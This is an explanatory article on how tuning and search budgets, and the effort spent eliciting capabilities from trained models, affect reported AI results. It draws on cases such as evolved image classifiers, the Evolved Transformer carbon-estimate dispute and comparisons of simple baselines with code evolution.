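# Comparing hand-tuned and automatically searched AI systems, and what unequal tuning means for capability elicitation

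## What are tuning, search and elicitation?

In machine learning, tuning means trying different settings for an AI system and keeping the ones that score best. A person can do this by hand, or a program can do it automatically, which is usually called search. Elicitation is similar work on a model that has already been trained. An evaluator tries prompts, tools and other aids to find out how much the model can do. The effort put into tuning, search or elicitation affects the resulting scores, but tables of results often don't report it.

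### What training sets and what it leaves open

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Before training starts, someone has to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers and the size of each shift (the learning rate). One complete set of choices is a configuration. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2019), in *Tunability*, describe three ways to choose one: accept the software's default values, set the values by hand from experience or published advice, or run a tuning procedure.

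Why not let training pick the hyperparameters too? Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, answer with logistic regression, a simple classifier. Its training program minimises the error on the training examples plus a penalty for large weights, and one hyperparameter sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there to stop the classifier from fitting accidents in the training data. If the program could adjust the strength as well, it would turn it down to the lowest permitted value whatever the data, because that always makes the total smaller, and the penalty would no longer do anything. So the choice has to happen in an outer loop, around training. In the notation of Franceschi and colleagues, a learning algorithm A takes training data D and a configuration λ and returns a trained model, and a measure M gives that model's error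 on separate data V. Tuning looks for the λ that minimises

f(λ) = M(A(D, λ), V).

Each new value of f normally costs a whole training run, which is what makes tuning expensive.

A tuning procedure's search space is the set of configurations it can reach, and people choose that set. A 2015 experiment by Yogatama and colleagues, recounted by Franceschi and colleagues, shows how much this choice can matter. The task was to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. Logistic regression with seven tuned hyperparameters reached 91.56% accuracy. Two convolutional neural networks, a far more elaborate kind of model and the state of the art at the time, reached 91.58% and 92.22%. Logistic regression came this close partly because the search space included how the program turned text into numbers, for instance whether it counted only single words or also pairs and triples. Other researchers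 had fixed that step in advance and tuned only what came after it.

Language models require further choices after training. They need a prompt and often a scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. Both are part of the configuration, just as the learning rate is. A person can write the prompt, but the survey *How to Ask the AI* (2026) also includes a family of methods in which an optimisation program constructs it.

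### How people and programs search

In manual tuning, a researcher runs one configuration, looks at the result, changes something and runs it again. This needs no extra software, and the researcher gets a feel for how the system behaves. According to *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012), the major drawback of manual tuning is that the results are hard for other people to reproduce.

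In grid search, the researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter and a program runs every combination. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of hyperparameters. Trying five values for each of six hyperparameters takes 15,625 runs.

Random search draws each configuration independently at random from the search space and keeps the best. Bergstra and Bengio found it more efficient than grid search, because on most data sets only a few hyperparameters matter much. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a three-by-three grid tests three values of it three times each, while nine random draws test nine different values.

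Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to choose the next trial, unlike grid search and random search. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to predict the scores of untried configurations, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picks the next trial by weighing a good predicted score against the chance to learn about an unexplored region. DeepMind used this method to tune AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and raised its win rate in games against itself from 50% to 66.5%.

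Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. In each round, or generation, the program discards the worse candidates and alters or combines the better ones to make new ones. *Grid Search, Random Search, Genetic Algorithm* (2019) compares the process to natural selection, with each individual representing one point in the search space. Some researchers have evolved entire image classifiers this way.

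Neural architecture search is the search for a neural network's structure. It can use random sampling, evolution or other strategies. Franceschi and colleagues date the field to a 2017 paper by Zoph and Le, who trained one neural network to propose designs for others.

In practice, people combine hand tuning with automatic search. A person decides which hyperparameters the program may vary and over what range, and many researchers run a grid, look at the results, then run a finer grid around the best point. The two methods differ more sharply in what gets recorded. A search program can log every trial, but the steps someone took to reach a configuration by hand are hard to retrace, and there may be no record of the failed attempts. Franceschi and colleagues want researchers to publish the search algorithm, the resources it used and the search space along with their results. For hand-tuned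 systems, this would require notes that few people usually keep.

### Why the choice and the score need separate data

Any measured score depends partly on luck, so picking the configuration with the best score favors lucky configurations as well as good ones. Suppose a researcher tries 100 configurations that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each one on 500 examples. The measured scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 scores will be around 84.5%. On new examples, the winning configuration will score about 80%, its true accuracy.

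For this reason, researchers divide their data. They choose a configuration by its score on a development set, also called a validation set, and then score it once on a test set that they didn't use to make the choice. In one experiment with images of handwritten digits, Bergstra and Bengio used 10,000 images for training, 2,000 for choosing a configuration and 50,000 for the final test. If researchers change the configuration after seeing the test score and then test again, they have begun to tune on the test set, which inflates the score again.

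Manual tuning carries the same risk as automatic search. Franceschi and colleagues warn that someone who studies the results after every trial may unintentionally exploit patterns in the development data. A separate test set removes the resulting score inflation in either case, but it does not correct for unequal amounts of search. The best of 100 configurations may really be better than the best of three, and its higher test score will then be accurate, even though the advantage came from the longer search.

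### Run cost and search budget

Every result has a run cost and a search budget. The run cost is the resources needed to train or run the chosen configuration once. The search budget is everything spent on choosing that configuration, including trials, computing power, money and human hours. If somebody trains 100 networks for 2 hours each and picks the best, the run cost is 2 hours and the search budget is 200 hours of training. These figures are realistic for a modest project. Franceschi and colleagues report that ResNet-50, a common image network, takes more than 2 hours to train on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, on one type of rented cloud machine.

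The size of a search budget depends on the unit used to measure it. A laboratory with 100 machines can run all 100 trials at once and finish in 2 hours, but it still uses 200 machine-hours. Some search programs stop unpromising runs early, so 100 trials use well under 200 machine-hours. If a researcher spends two weeks trying 30 configurations of the same network by hand, the search budget is 60 machine-hours and two weeks of skilled work. A paper that gives only the training time of the final network reports 2 hours in all these cases.

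Companies that train large models also spend only a minority of their research and development compute budget on final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in such spending in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%, based on totals disclosed in stock-market filings. Only part of the remainder is search budget in the sense used here, because it also pays for basic research, generating training data and models that are never released. The estimates also have wide error bars. Still, the cost of the final run is far below the full cost of developing a model.

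### Elicitation

A trained language model has fixed weights, but its score on a task still depends on how people use it. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, describes elicitation as work that unlocks or enhances a model's latent abilities after training. Much of this work concerns the prompt, where an evaluator can include worked examples (few-shot prompting), ask the model to break a task into parts, or ask it to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain of thought). According to *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), chain of thought often allows models to solve problems they otherwise could not.

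Other techniques change what surrounds the model. The evaluator can give it access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet, or add a scaffold that takes it through a long task step by step. The evaluator can also sample many answers and select the best one, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights with a small amount of extra training. It is a borderline case, since it produces a slightly different model, but evaluators commonly count it as elicitation because a user with access to the weights could do the same.

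These methods matter more than they did a few years ago. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including using more computing power when a model generates output. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises the requirements of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate their models, and must match what a plausible misuser could achieve.

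Methodologically, elicitation is a form of tuning. The prompt, tools, scaffold and number of samples form a configuration, and the evaluator tries several and keeps the best, using up a search budget in the process. As with other tuning, evaluators need to guard against overfitting. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advises them to improve their set-up on a development suite of tasks before running the test suite, and to treat a much higher score on the development suite as a possible sign of overfitting. METR calls its own recommendations informed guesses, and the AI Security Institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". Much of the search therefore relies on the evaluators' judgement, as it does in manual tuning. If they miss a better configuration, there is an elicitation gap, the difference between a model's measured score and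 what it could reach with better elicitation.

### What a difference in scores can mean

In 2012 Snoek and colleagues took a small convolutional network that had state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-10 at the time, with hyperparameters set by a human expert. They kept the network's design and used Bayesian optimisation to choose new hyperparameters. Franceschi and colleagues report that the test error fell by 3%. Because the design hadn't changed, the gain clearly came from the new hyperparameters. If Snoek and colleagues had also changed the design, and compared their tuned version with the old network at its old settings, readers might well have credited the new design with the whole improvement.

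Most published comparisons are of that second kind. They compare a new system with a baseline, the existing system or method it is meant to beat, and the two have rarely had the same search budget. The baseline may be under-tuned, meaning that its configuration is clearly worse than one a modest search would have found. One remedy is to plot each system's expected best score against the search budget and compare the resulting budget curves instead of two single scores. Tests of dangerous capabilities often compare a model with a fixed threshold, and too little search makes the model look less capable, and so safer, than it is. In both settings the score depends on the system and on the effort put into tuning it, and the published figure does not separate the two.

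## Why are hand-designed and evolved models hard to compare on accuracy, time and compute?

In 2017 a team at Google used evolutionary search to produce image classifiers whose accuracy fell within the range of hand-designed networks published in the previous year. The team estimated how much computing the whole search had used, but had no matching estimate for the hand-designed networks, because designers rarely publish one. Later attempts to compare the two kinds of model have also lacked this estimate.

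### The 2017 experiment

Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, wanted a search that needed no human help once it had started. They kept a population of 1,000 networks and measured each one's accuracy on a development set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used a method called tournament selection. At each step, a computer picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one and copied the other. It then made one random change to the copy, trained it and added it to the population. In the main experiments, 250 computers did this in parallel without waiting for one another.

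There were eleven kinds of random changes, or mutations, and most altered the network's structure. They could insert or remove a convolution (a layer that slides small filters across the image), change the size or number of its filters, or add or remove a skip connection, which carries a signal past some of the layers. Other mutations changed the learning rate, reset the weights, or left the network unchanged so that it trained for longer. Real and colleagues chose these mutations because they resemble what a human designer might try. Every network in the first population had a single layer and no convolutions, and performed very badly.

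Each copy kept its parent's weights in the layers that still matched. Inheriting weights mattered because each network trained for only 25,600 steps, too few to train a large network from scratch. Without this inheritance, accuracy fell to 92.2%.

To estimate the cost of a search, Real and colleagues added up the arithmetic for every network in it:

C = Σ (Ft × Nt + Fv × Nv)

Here Ft is the number of operations needed to train a network on one batch of images, and Nt is the number of training batches. Fv and Nv are the same quantities for measuring accuracy on the development set. The sum includes the networks that the program discarded, so C measures the compute used by the whole search, not just by the final network. C is approximate because it leaves out work such as loading images and moving data in memory.

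The team ran the search five times. The resulting networks had an average test accuracy of 94.1%, and the one with the best development score reached 94.6%. Each run used about 9×10^19 operations on average, and all five together used 4×10^20. The 94.6% result should be reported with the five-run total, because picking the best network required all five runs.

### Accuracy

Real and colleagues compared their network with hand-designed ones and marked which of those their search could in principle have reached. Four rows from their comparison are below.

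| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Inside the search space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 1.7 million | 93.4% | Yes |
| Evolved network | 5.4 million | 94.6% | Yes |
| Wide ResNet 28-10 | 36.5 million | 96.0% | Yes |
| DenseNet | 25.6 million | 96.7% | No |

The evolved network had three times as many weights as ResNet and beat it by 1.2 percentage points, but lost to DenseNet by 2.1. The search could not have found DenseNet on any budget, because DenseNet was outside the search space. Wide ResNet, a better network that people had found, was inside the search space, but the search missed it. A longer search might have found it, but we can't tell from this experiment.

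Designing these networks by hand also took a large search. Real and colleagues credit the state of the art to "many years of focused investigation by hundreds of researchers". Nobody had added up those years, or the networks the researchers trained and abandoned.

The evolved network also benefited from that work. Real and colleagues took their method for varying training images from the ResNet paper, and their mutations could add skip connections, which are central to ResNet. The search still had to arrange the parts, but people had already worked out which parts were useful. So the accuracies in the table don't show what evolution can do without human designers.

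### Time and compute

One of the team's control experiments shows that a comparison can be fair in hours but very uneven in operations. The team switched off selection, so the program copied and deleted networks at random. This version ran for the same time as evolution on the same hardware and reached 87.3% accuracy. But it used only 2×10^17 operations, about 1/450 of an average evolutionary run, because it produced many small networks that trained quickly, and the computers spent much of their time setting up each new one.

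If the team had matched the number of operations instead, the random version would have run for far longer and would probably have scored higher. Both ways of matching are reasonable, because a laboratory that rents machines by the hour cares about time, while someone studying the search method may care more about how much training it uses.

Human design makes choosing a unit even harder, because its search budget includes skilled work as well as machine time. That work has a price, but there is no agreed way to convert it into operations or machine-hours.

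### The dash in the search-cost column

Later papers on neural architecture search often have a column for search cost, usually in GPU-days (one graphics processor running for one day). In the results table of *HMCNAS* (Lopes and Alexandre, 2020), the hand-designed DenseNet-BC has an error rate of 3.46% and a dash under search cost. A network from Zoph and Le's automated search has an error rate of 3.65% and took 22,400 GPU-days to find. Someone skimming the table could easily read the dash as zero and conclude that the better network took no compute to find.

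In *How to Simplify Search*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2021) list 2,600 GPU-days for the 2017 evolutionary search but only a dash for each of four manual designs. They explain that a dash means the original paper did not provide the figure. For at least one of the four, Wide ResNet, the true figure can't be zero. Real and colleagues cite its designers as an example of researchers who used grid search, which is a simpler form of automated search.

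The numbers that do appear in such columns also need checking. Ma and colleagues give 3.15 GPU-days for AmoebaNet, an evolved network from 2018. Its developers reported using 450 GPUs for about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days, so the entry looks like an error by a factor of a thousand. Readers can spot the discrepancy because the developers published their compute use, but they have no figure to check where a table has only a dash.

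### How borrowed knowledge hides the budget

*Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (Abreu, 2019), a bachelor's thesis, compared manual, random and evolutionary search on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For the manual search, Abreu looked for a network that already worked on MNIST and found one in the example code of Keras, a popular programming library. It had two hidden layers of 512 units each. Abreu removed one component, dropout, because the thesis did not cover techniques of that kind, and trained the result. It did poorly, so Abreu changed the function that each unit applies to its input and trained again. Abreu ended the manual search with this second network, which averaged 97.3% accuracy on the test images.

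The evolutionary search tried 200 networks, and the random search tried either 100 or 200 (the thesis gives both figures). The best network from each also had two hidden layers and reached about 97.3% accuracy. Manual search took around a hundredth as many trials.

Most of that advantage came from the Keras example. Whoever wrote it had already chosen the number of layers, their width and the training method, and Abreu's two trials started from those choices. The original example, with dropout, had a reported accuracy of 98.4%, higher than any of the three searches achieved. Abreu acknowledges that the computing needs of manual search in practice are "difficult, if not impossible" to quantify.

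The thesis is weak evidence about which method is best. MNIST is an easy task where many networks score about the same, and Abreu reports only one run of random search and one of each version of evolution. The evolutionary search also used test accuracy to choose its networks, which may have slightly inflated their reported accuracy. But the thesis is a clear example of how an accurate count of trials can leave out most of the search.

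Automated searches borrow in the same way. Lopes and Alexandre wanted a method that needed no human knowledge of the specific task, and their search took only 0.23 GPU-days. They built its search space from 34 existing networks, including ResNet and DenseNet, which they describe as the product of years of expertise and trial and error. The 0.23 GPU-days don't include that earlier work. Four of the 34 networks are versions of MNASNet, which came from an automated search, so the method draws on earlier automated search as well as human design.

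In *Neural Architecture Transfer*, Lu, Sreekumar and colleagues (2020) likewise searched among variants of MobileNetV2, an existing family of small networks. They first trained one large network that contained all the candidates as parts, which took about six days on eight GPUs, or 48 GPU-days. They then adapted it to ten other image datasets. Dividing the initial training time equally among the ten gives 4.8 GPU-days each, but someone who needed a network for only one of them would have to count all 48.

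### A controlled comparison of search methods

Comparisons are much easier when all the methods are search programs. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) compared evolution with random search and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning method was of the kind Zoph and Le introduced, in which a network proposes designs and learns from their scores. All three methods used the same code to build, train and score each network. They also used the same search space, in which people had fixed the overall layout and the program chose the contents of two repeating modules.

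The team ran each method five times and stopped each run after 20,000 networks. Evolution and reinforcement learning ended at similar accuracies, both above random search. Evolution reached half of the final accuracy in roughly half the time reinforcement learning took. The networks it found also needed fewer operations to classify an image.

The team also recorded how much they had tuned each search method. They tried five settings for evolution. For reinforcement learning, they started from values that its original developers had already tuned and tried eight learning rates. They acknowledge that more careful tuning might have put reinforcement learning ahead. Still, a reader can see how much tuning each method received, which is seldom possible with a hand-designed network.

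This kind of control takes a lot of compute. One run used 450 GPUs for about seven days, so fifteen runs of that length would take around 47,000 GPU-days. Most of the evidence also comes from one search space and one image dataset, although smaller experiments on other combinations gave similar results.

Real and colleagues also compared their best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, with the published results for NASNet-A, which came from the original reinforcement-learning search. At nearly the same size, AmoebaNet-A had a test error of 3.34% and NASNet-A had 3.41%. They were more careful about this comparison, calling it "not entirely controlled" because they could not confirm that the training code was identical or that both teams had run the same number of experiments. The 0.07-point gap is also about as large as the 0.06-point uncertainty they gave for their own result.

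The same paper also compares AmoebaNet-A with hand-designed networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures, where it leads the best of them by 1.3 percentage points at a similar size. Real and colleagues don't repeat their warning for this comparison, but both reasons for it apply more strongly here. The hand-designed networks came from several teams with different training code, and the number of experiments behind each is unknown. Real and colleagues report that one of their training techniques added 0.3 points on ImageNet by itself, so part of AmoebaNet-A's lead may come from its training rather than its evolved structure.

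### The Evolved Transformer dispute

Even when a search is recorded, it can be hard for outsiders to estimate the resources it used. The Transformer is a 2017 network design that researchers use mainly for processing language. In 2019, So, Le and Liang at Google used an automated search to find a more efficient variant, the Evolved Transformer. That year, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated that the search had emitted the equivalent of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower.

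Patterson and colleagues explain how Strubell's team estimated the search's emissions. The search took 979 million training steps, as So's team had reported. Strubell's team multiplied this by 0.00028 hours per step, eight GPUs and about 0.29 pounds of emissions per GPU-hour, which gives 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes. The number of steps was right, but the assumed emissions per step were too high.

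Strubell's team had assumed that every step trained a full-size model, but to save money the search had used a smaller version of the Transformer and processed one eighth as much text per step. Correcting for this divides the estimate by 18.7 and leaves 15.2 tonnes. Strubell's team had also assumed ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre, whereas the search ran on Google's own chips in one of its more efficient data centres. This accounts for the rest of the difference, almost another factor of five.

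Google had an interest in the lower figure, and everyone who ran the original search co-wrote the correction. The larger part of the correction is still easy to check, because So's paper had described the smaller model and the smaller batches of text, though in scattered places. The factor of five rests on Google's own measurements of power use. Patterson and colleagues agree that the necessary details were hard to piece together, and they don't treat the original error as careless. Strubell made suggestions for their paper.

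Other writers then added a second mistake. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports that some papers took the 284 tonnes to be the emissions from training one Evolved Transformer, confusing the search budget with the run cost. Training the medium-sized version once takes 120 hours of chip time, costs about $40 and emits 2.4 kilograms, so the figure those papers used was too high by a factor of about 120,000.

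A search can also save more emissions than it produces if people reuse the result. Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot whose training emitted 96.4 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues estimate that using the ordinary Transformer would have emitted 48.5 tonnes more, so the reuse saved 15 times what the search had emitted. That estimate may be too high, because it implies a saving of about a third, while their own measurements on a translation task showed 25%. At 25%, the reuse would have saved about 32 tonnes, still ten times what the search emitted.

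However, the benefit depends heavily on the size of the model. Patterson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that architecture search is a net gain for the environment if people train the resulting model "more than a few times". Training Meena once was enough to recover the energy used in the search. For the small translation model, a training run on the same chips uses 30 kilowatt-hours with the Evolved Transformer and 40 with the ordinary Transformer. The search used 7,500 kilowatt-hours, so it would take about 750 runs to recover that energy.

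During the dispute, nobody gave a figure for the resources used to design the original Transformer. Patterson and colleagues say that researchers rarely, if ever, report all the resources used to develop a model, so they could not compare the search with earlier work. The critics could argue about the Evolved Transformer because So's team had published a count of training steps.

### A ledger of costs

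The list below separates the resources that these comparisons tend to mix up. It includes reuse because reuse determines how many later projects the other resources are spread over.

| Entry | Hand-designed model | Evolved or otherwise searched model |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | Often known. Transformer: 40 kWh | Often known. Evolved Transformer: 30 kWh |
| Automated search | Usually a dash, even where the designers ran a grid search, as for Wide ResNet | Often known. Evolved Transformer: 7,500 kWh. AmoebaNet: about 3,150 GPU-days per run |
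| Human trial and error | Almost never known. For image networks, years of work by hundreds of researchers | Seldom known. For AmoebaNet, five settings of the search method |
| Inherited knowledge | Earlier networks and published examples, such as the Keras code that Abreu used | The search space and training methods, such as the 34 networks that Lopes and Alexandre used |
| Reuse | Wide, but nobody has added it up | Sometimes estimated. Meena: 48.5 tonnes of emissions saved |

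The searched model's column is more complete, but it also has gaps. Real and colleagues say they designed their 2017 algorithm by "iterating on CIFAR-10", the same images on which they reported their main result. Their count of 4×10^20 operations covers the five final runs but not the earlier experiments that shaped the algorithm. The human search that preceded the automated one is therefore largely uncounted, as it is for a hand-designed network.

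Patterson and colleagues suggested in 2021 that researchers might learn to estimate the total resources used in development from those used in the final run, but the ratios they give vary too widely for a rule of thumb. In one automated search, the exploration used about as many resources as the final training run. The search for the Evolved Transformer emitted 1,347 times as much carbon as one training run of the resulting model, and the search for a successor called Primer emitted 1,618 times as much. Epoch AI's estimate that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024 falls between these extremes, but it describes a whole company rather than one model.

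The rows are also hard to add together because they use different units and because inherited knowledge can be counted more than once. If an evolved network borrows from ResNet, its total should arguably include some of the work of designing ResNet, but so should the total for every hand-designed network that borrowed from it. There is no obvious way to divide that work among them.

### What can still be compared

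Some fair comparisons between hand-designed and evolved models are still possible despite the many blanks. Someone who wants to use a finished model needs to know how accurate it is and how much time and compute it takes to train and run. They don't need to know how much the search took, because other people have already done it.

The Evolved Transformer compares well with the original Transformer on these terms. Its medium-sized version matches the accuracy of the original's large version with 36% fewer training operations. It trains in 0.62 days instead of 0.81 on eight of Google's chips. Patterson and colleagues measured both models on the same hardware, so neither the uncounted design effort nor the dispute over emissions affects the result.

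In their 2018 paper on image classifiers, Real and colleagues report ImageNet accuracy alongside the number of multiply-add operations, a common measure of the compute needed to run a network.

| Network | Origin | Multiply-adds (billions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet V2 | People | 13.2 | 80.4% |
| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution | 23.1 | 82.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | People | 31.5 | 80.9% |
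| Dual-Path-Net-131 | People | 32.0 | 81.5% |
| PolyNet | People | 34.7 | 81.3% |
| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged | Evolution | 104 | 83.9% |

The smaller AmoebaNet-A is more accurate than three of the hand-designed networks and needs at least a quarter fewer operations. Its advantage over Inception-ResNet V2 is less clear, since it gains 2.4 points of accuracy but needs 75% more operations. The enlarged AmoebaNet-A has the highest accuracy in the table but needs three times as many operations as PolyNet. The table includes no hand-designed network with a similar number of operations, so the enlarged version's accuracy is little evidence for or against evolution as a way of designing networks.

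The number of operations a model performs is an imperfect measure of the time and energy it takes to run. Patterson and colleagues (2022) point out that fetching a number from main memory can use about 6,000 times as much energy as a simple calculation. One automated search found models that ran faster despite using 2.4 times as many operations. A buyer choosing between a hand-designed and an evolved network should therefore time both on the hardware that will run them.

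Comparing finished models won't tell a laboratory whether to hire a designer or pay for a search, but an experiment could. A human expert and a search program would start from the same published networks and work on a new task, with the same limit on computing and a log of every trial. The experimenters would still have to put a price on the expert's hours, but they would not have to work out what ResNet cost to design, because both sides would start with it.

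## How much of a searched system's advantage comes from the search?

A system found by automated search can beat a hand-designed one for reasons that have little to do with how the search works. Its advantage can come from four sources: the search algorithm, the search space, the training recipe and domain knowledge. The algorithm is the rule for deciding what to try next, such as evolution or random sampling. The training recipe is how each candidate is trained, including the length of training and the variations applied to the training images. Domain knowledge is what people tell the search about the problem, for example in a prompt or a starting program. People usually supply the last three, so an advantage credited entirely to the algorithm may come partly from human work.

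To measure one source, researchers have to change it while keeping the other three and the search budget the same. The standard control for the search algorithm is random search. If random search in the same space does just as well, trying many candidates may have helped, but the more elaborate algorithm did not.

### Random search as a control

Early papers on neural architecture search often included random search, but in a weak form. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) point out that the paper introducing ENAS, a leading method, compared it with a single random network. The paper introducing DARTS, another leading method, used 8 random networks on one benchmark and 24 on the other.

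Li and Talwalkar gave random search the same two GPU-days that DARTS had used on a text-prediction benchmark, but stopped unpromising networks early. The search got through more than 300 networks. The DARTS team's own random search had reached a perplexity of 59.4 (lower is better), 3.7 points behind DARTS at 55.7. With early stopping, random search reached 56.4, 0.7 points behind. A second version, in which all the candidates shared one set of weights, reached 55.5 on its first run and 56.5 on a repeat with different random seeds. Differences of a point or less between these methods are therefore weak evidence of which one is better.

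In the same comparison, automatically tuning the hyperparameters of a hand-designed network also worked well, lowering its perplexity from 57.3 to 56.3, equal to the published result for ENAS. Li and Talwalkar checked 12 recent papers introducing new search methods and found that none was exactly reproducible, because each lacked some of the code, the random seeds or a record of the tuning.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, separated the algorithm from the space and the recipe. For each of eight search methods, they drew eight networks at random from the method's own search space and trained them with the method's own recipe. They then ran the search eight times and trained those networks in the same way. Their measure was the relative improvement

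RI = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r,

where Acc_m is the mean accuracy of the searched networks and Acc_r is that of the random ones. This is a low bar, since a real random search would keep the best network it drew instead of taking the average. Even so, the searched networks did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations of method and image dataset.

The training recipe made a much larger difference than the search. Yang and colleagues trained eight random networks from the DARTS search space on CIFAR-10 with a range of recipes. The fullest recipe, which used wider networks, longer training and more data augmentation, beat the simplest by over 3 percentage points. The largest gain of any search method over random networks on CIFAR-10 had been 0.69 points. With the fullest recipe, the best of the eight networks reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result.

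The algorithms had so little effect because the search space contains few bad networks, which leaves little for any algorithm to gain. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. When they replaced the building blocks with deliberately worse ones, average accuracy fell by just 0.18 points, so the accuracy probably comes from the overall layout, which people had designed. The algorithm may matter more in other spaces, since Real and colleagues found that evolution outperformed random search in a different one.

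### Simple baselines against code evolution

In newer systems, a language model writes the candidates. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and the open-source ShinkaEvolve keep an archive of programs, prompt a language model to write better versions of some of them, and test the results. Researchers call this code evolution.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling also shows the model three programs from the previous round with their scores, picked at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of score. The test covered nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each method had a budget of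 $20 per problem and used models from the same family and a prompt with very little expert advice.

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling won four, tied two and lost three. These results are good evidence that ShinkaEvolve's extra components add little, but weaker evidence that independent sampling is as good as ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, so some results might change on a repeat. Bias against ShinkaEvolve seems unlikely, since its lead developer helped with the runs and the team adjusted its settings to make it more competitive.

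They also tested the effect of domain knowledge. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known result, suggests putting larger circles in the middle, and names a software package for optimising the radii. With this expert prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published packing in all three runs, compared with one of three with the minimal prompt. With so few runs, a split this favourable to the expert prompt would occur one time in five even if the prompt made no difference. But both simple methods did worse with the expert prompt than with the minimal one. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that someone wrote the expert prompt by watching ShinkaEvolve's mistakes and adding advice against them. If so, the prompt came from a human search that is left out of every budget, and giving every method the same prompt would not make the comparison fair.

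Changing the search space had a clearer effect. In one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain quantity as small as possible. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with functions built from four terms. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved this to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. This gain, which came from a change people made to the search space, was roughly twenty times the earlier one.

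### A searched scaffold against a majority vote

Gideoni and colleagues also used search to design scaffolds for answering questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest, with a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano. A scaffold could call the model up to ten times per question. The researchers searched in three ways, using independent sampling, an older system called ADAS, and ShinkaEvolve. Each method tried dozens of scaffolds on the 2024 contest, and the researchers tested the winners on the 2025 contest.

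All three winners lost to a simple majority vote, which needs no search and takes the model's most common answer after asking the same question five or ten times. Between the two contests, the searched scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points, while the majority vote's fell by about 5. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would affect both. The rest of the searched scaffolds' drop came mainly from selection noise, because each search had picked a scaffold that was lucky on the 2024 questions.

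When Gideoni and colleagues scored the scaffolds ten times each, ShinkaEvolve's winner had only a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling in a given run. They then retested independent sampling's most promising scaffolds before picking a winner, and the resulting scaffold was about as good as the ten-answer vote, a very simple human design. More careful scoring therefore helped more than a more complicated search algorithm, but only enough to roughly match that design.

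### When feedback helps

Evolution did better in a study of mobile networks. In a 5G network, a controller program divides radio capacity among several services, some of which have a guaranteed speed. If a service's signal becomes too weak to reach its guaranteed speed, the program should give its capacity to the others.

In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) had a language model write controllers and scored them in a simulator. Each method had ten runs of up to 64 proposals. On the scale below, 0% is a simple rule with fixed thresholds and 100% is a reference controller that always has the true state of the signal. The scores come from simulated signals that the searches had not used.

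| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 16.3% |
| Evolution from scratch | 32.1% |
| Evolution starting from the fixed-threshold rule | 51.0% |
| Rule written by hand by an expert | 58.9% |
| Evolution starting from the expert's rule | 64.9% |
| Evolution starting from an earlier evolved controller | 68.2% |

Prompting alone improved little after its first few proposals, while evolution was still improving at the end of its budget. Both used the same model, task description and simulator, so evolution's gain of about 16 points came from showing the model an earlier program with its score and a summary of what went wrong. Results varied a lot between runs, and the gain is only about twice its standard error. Both methods had the same number of proposals, but evolution cost more because it needs longer prompts.

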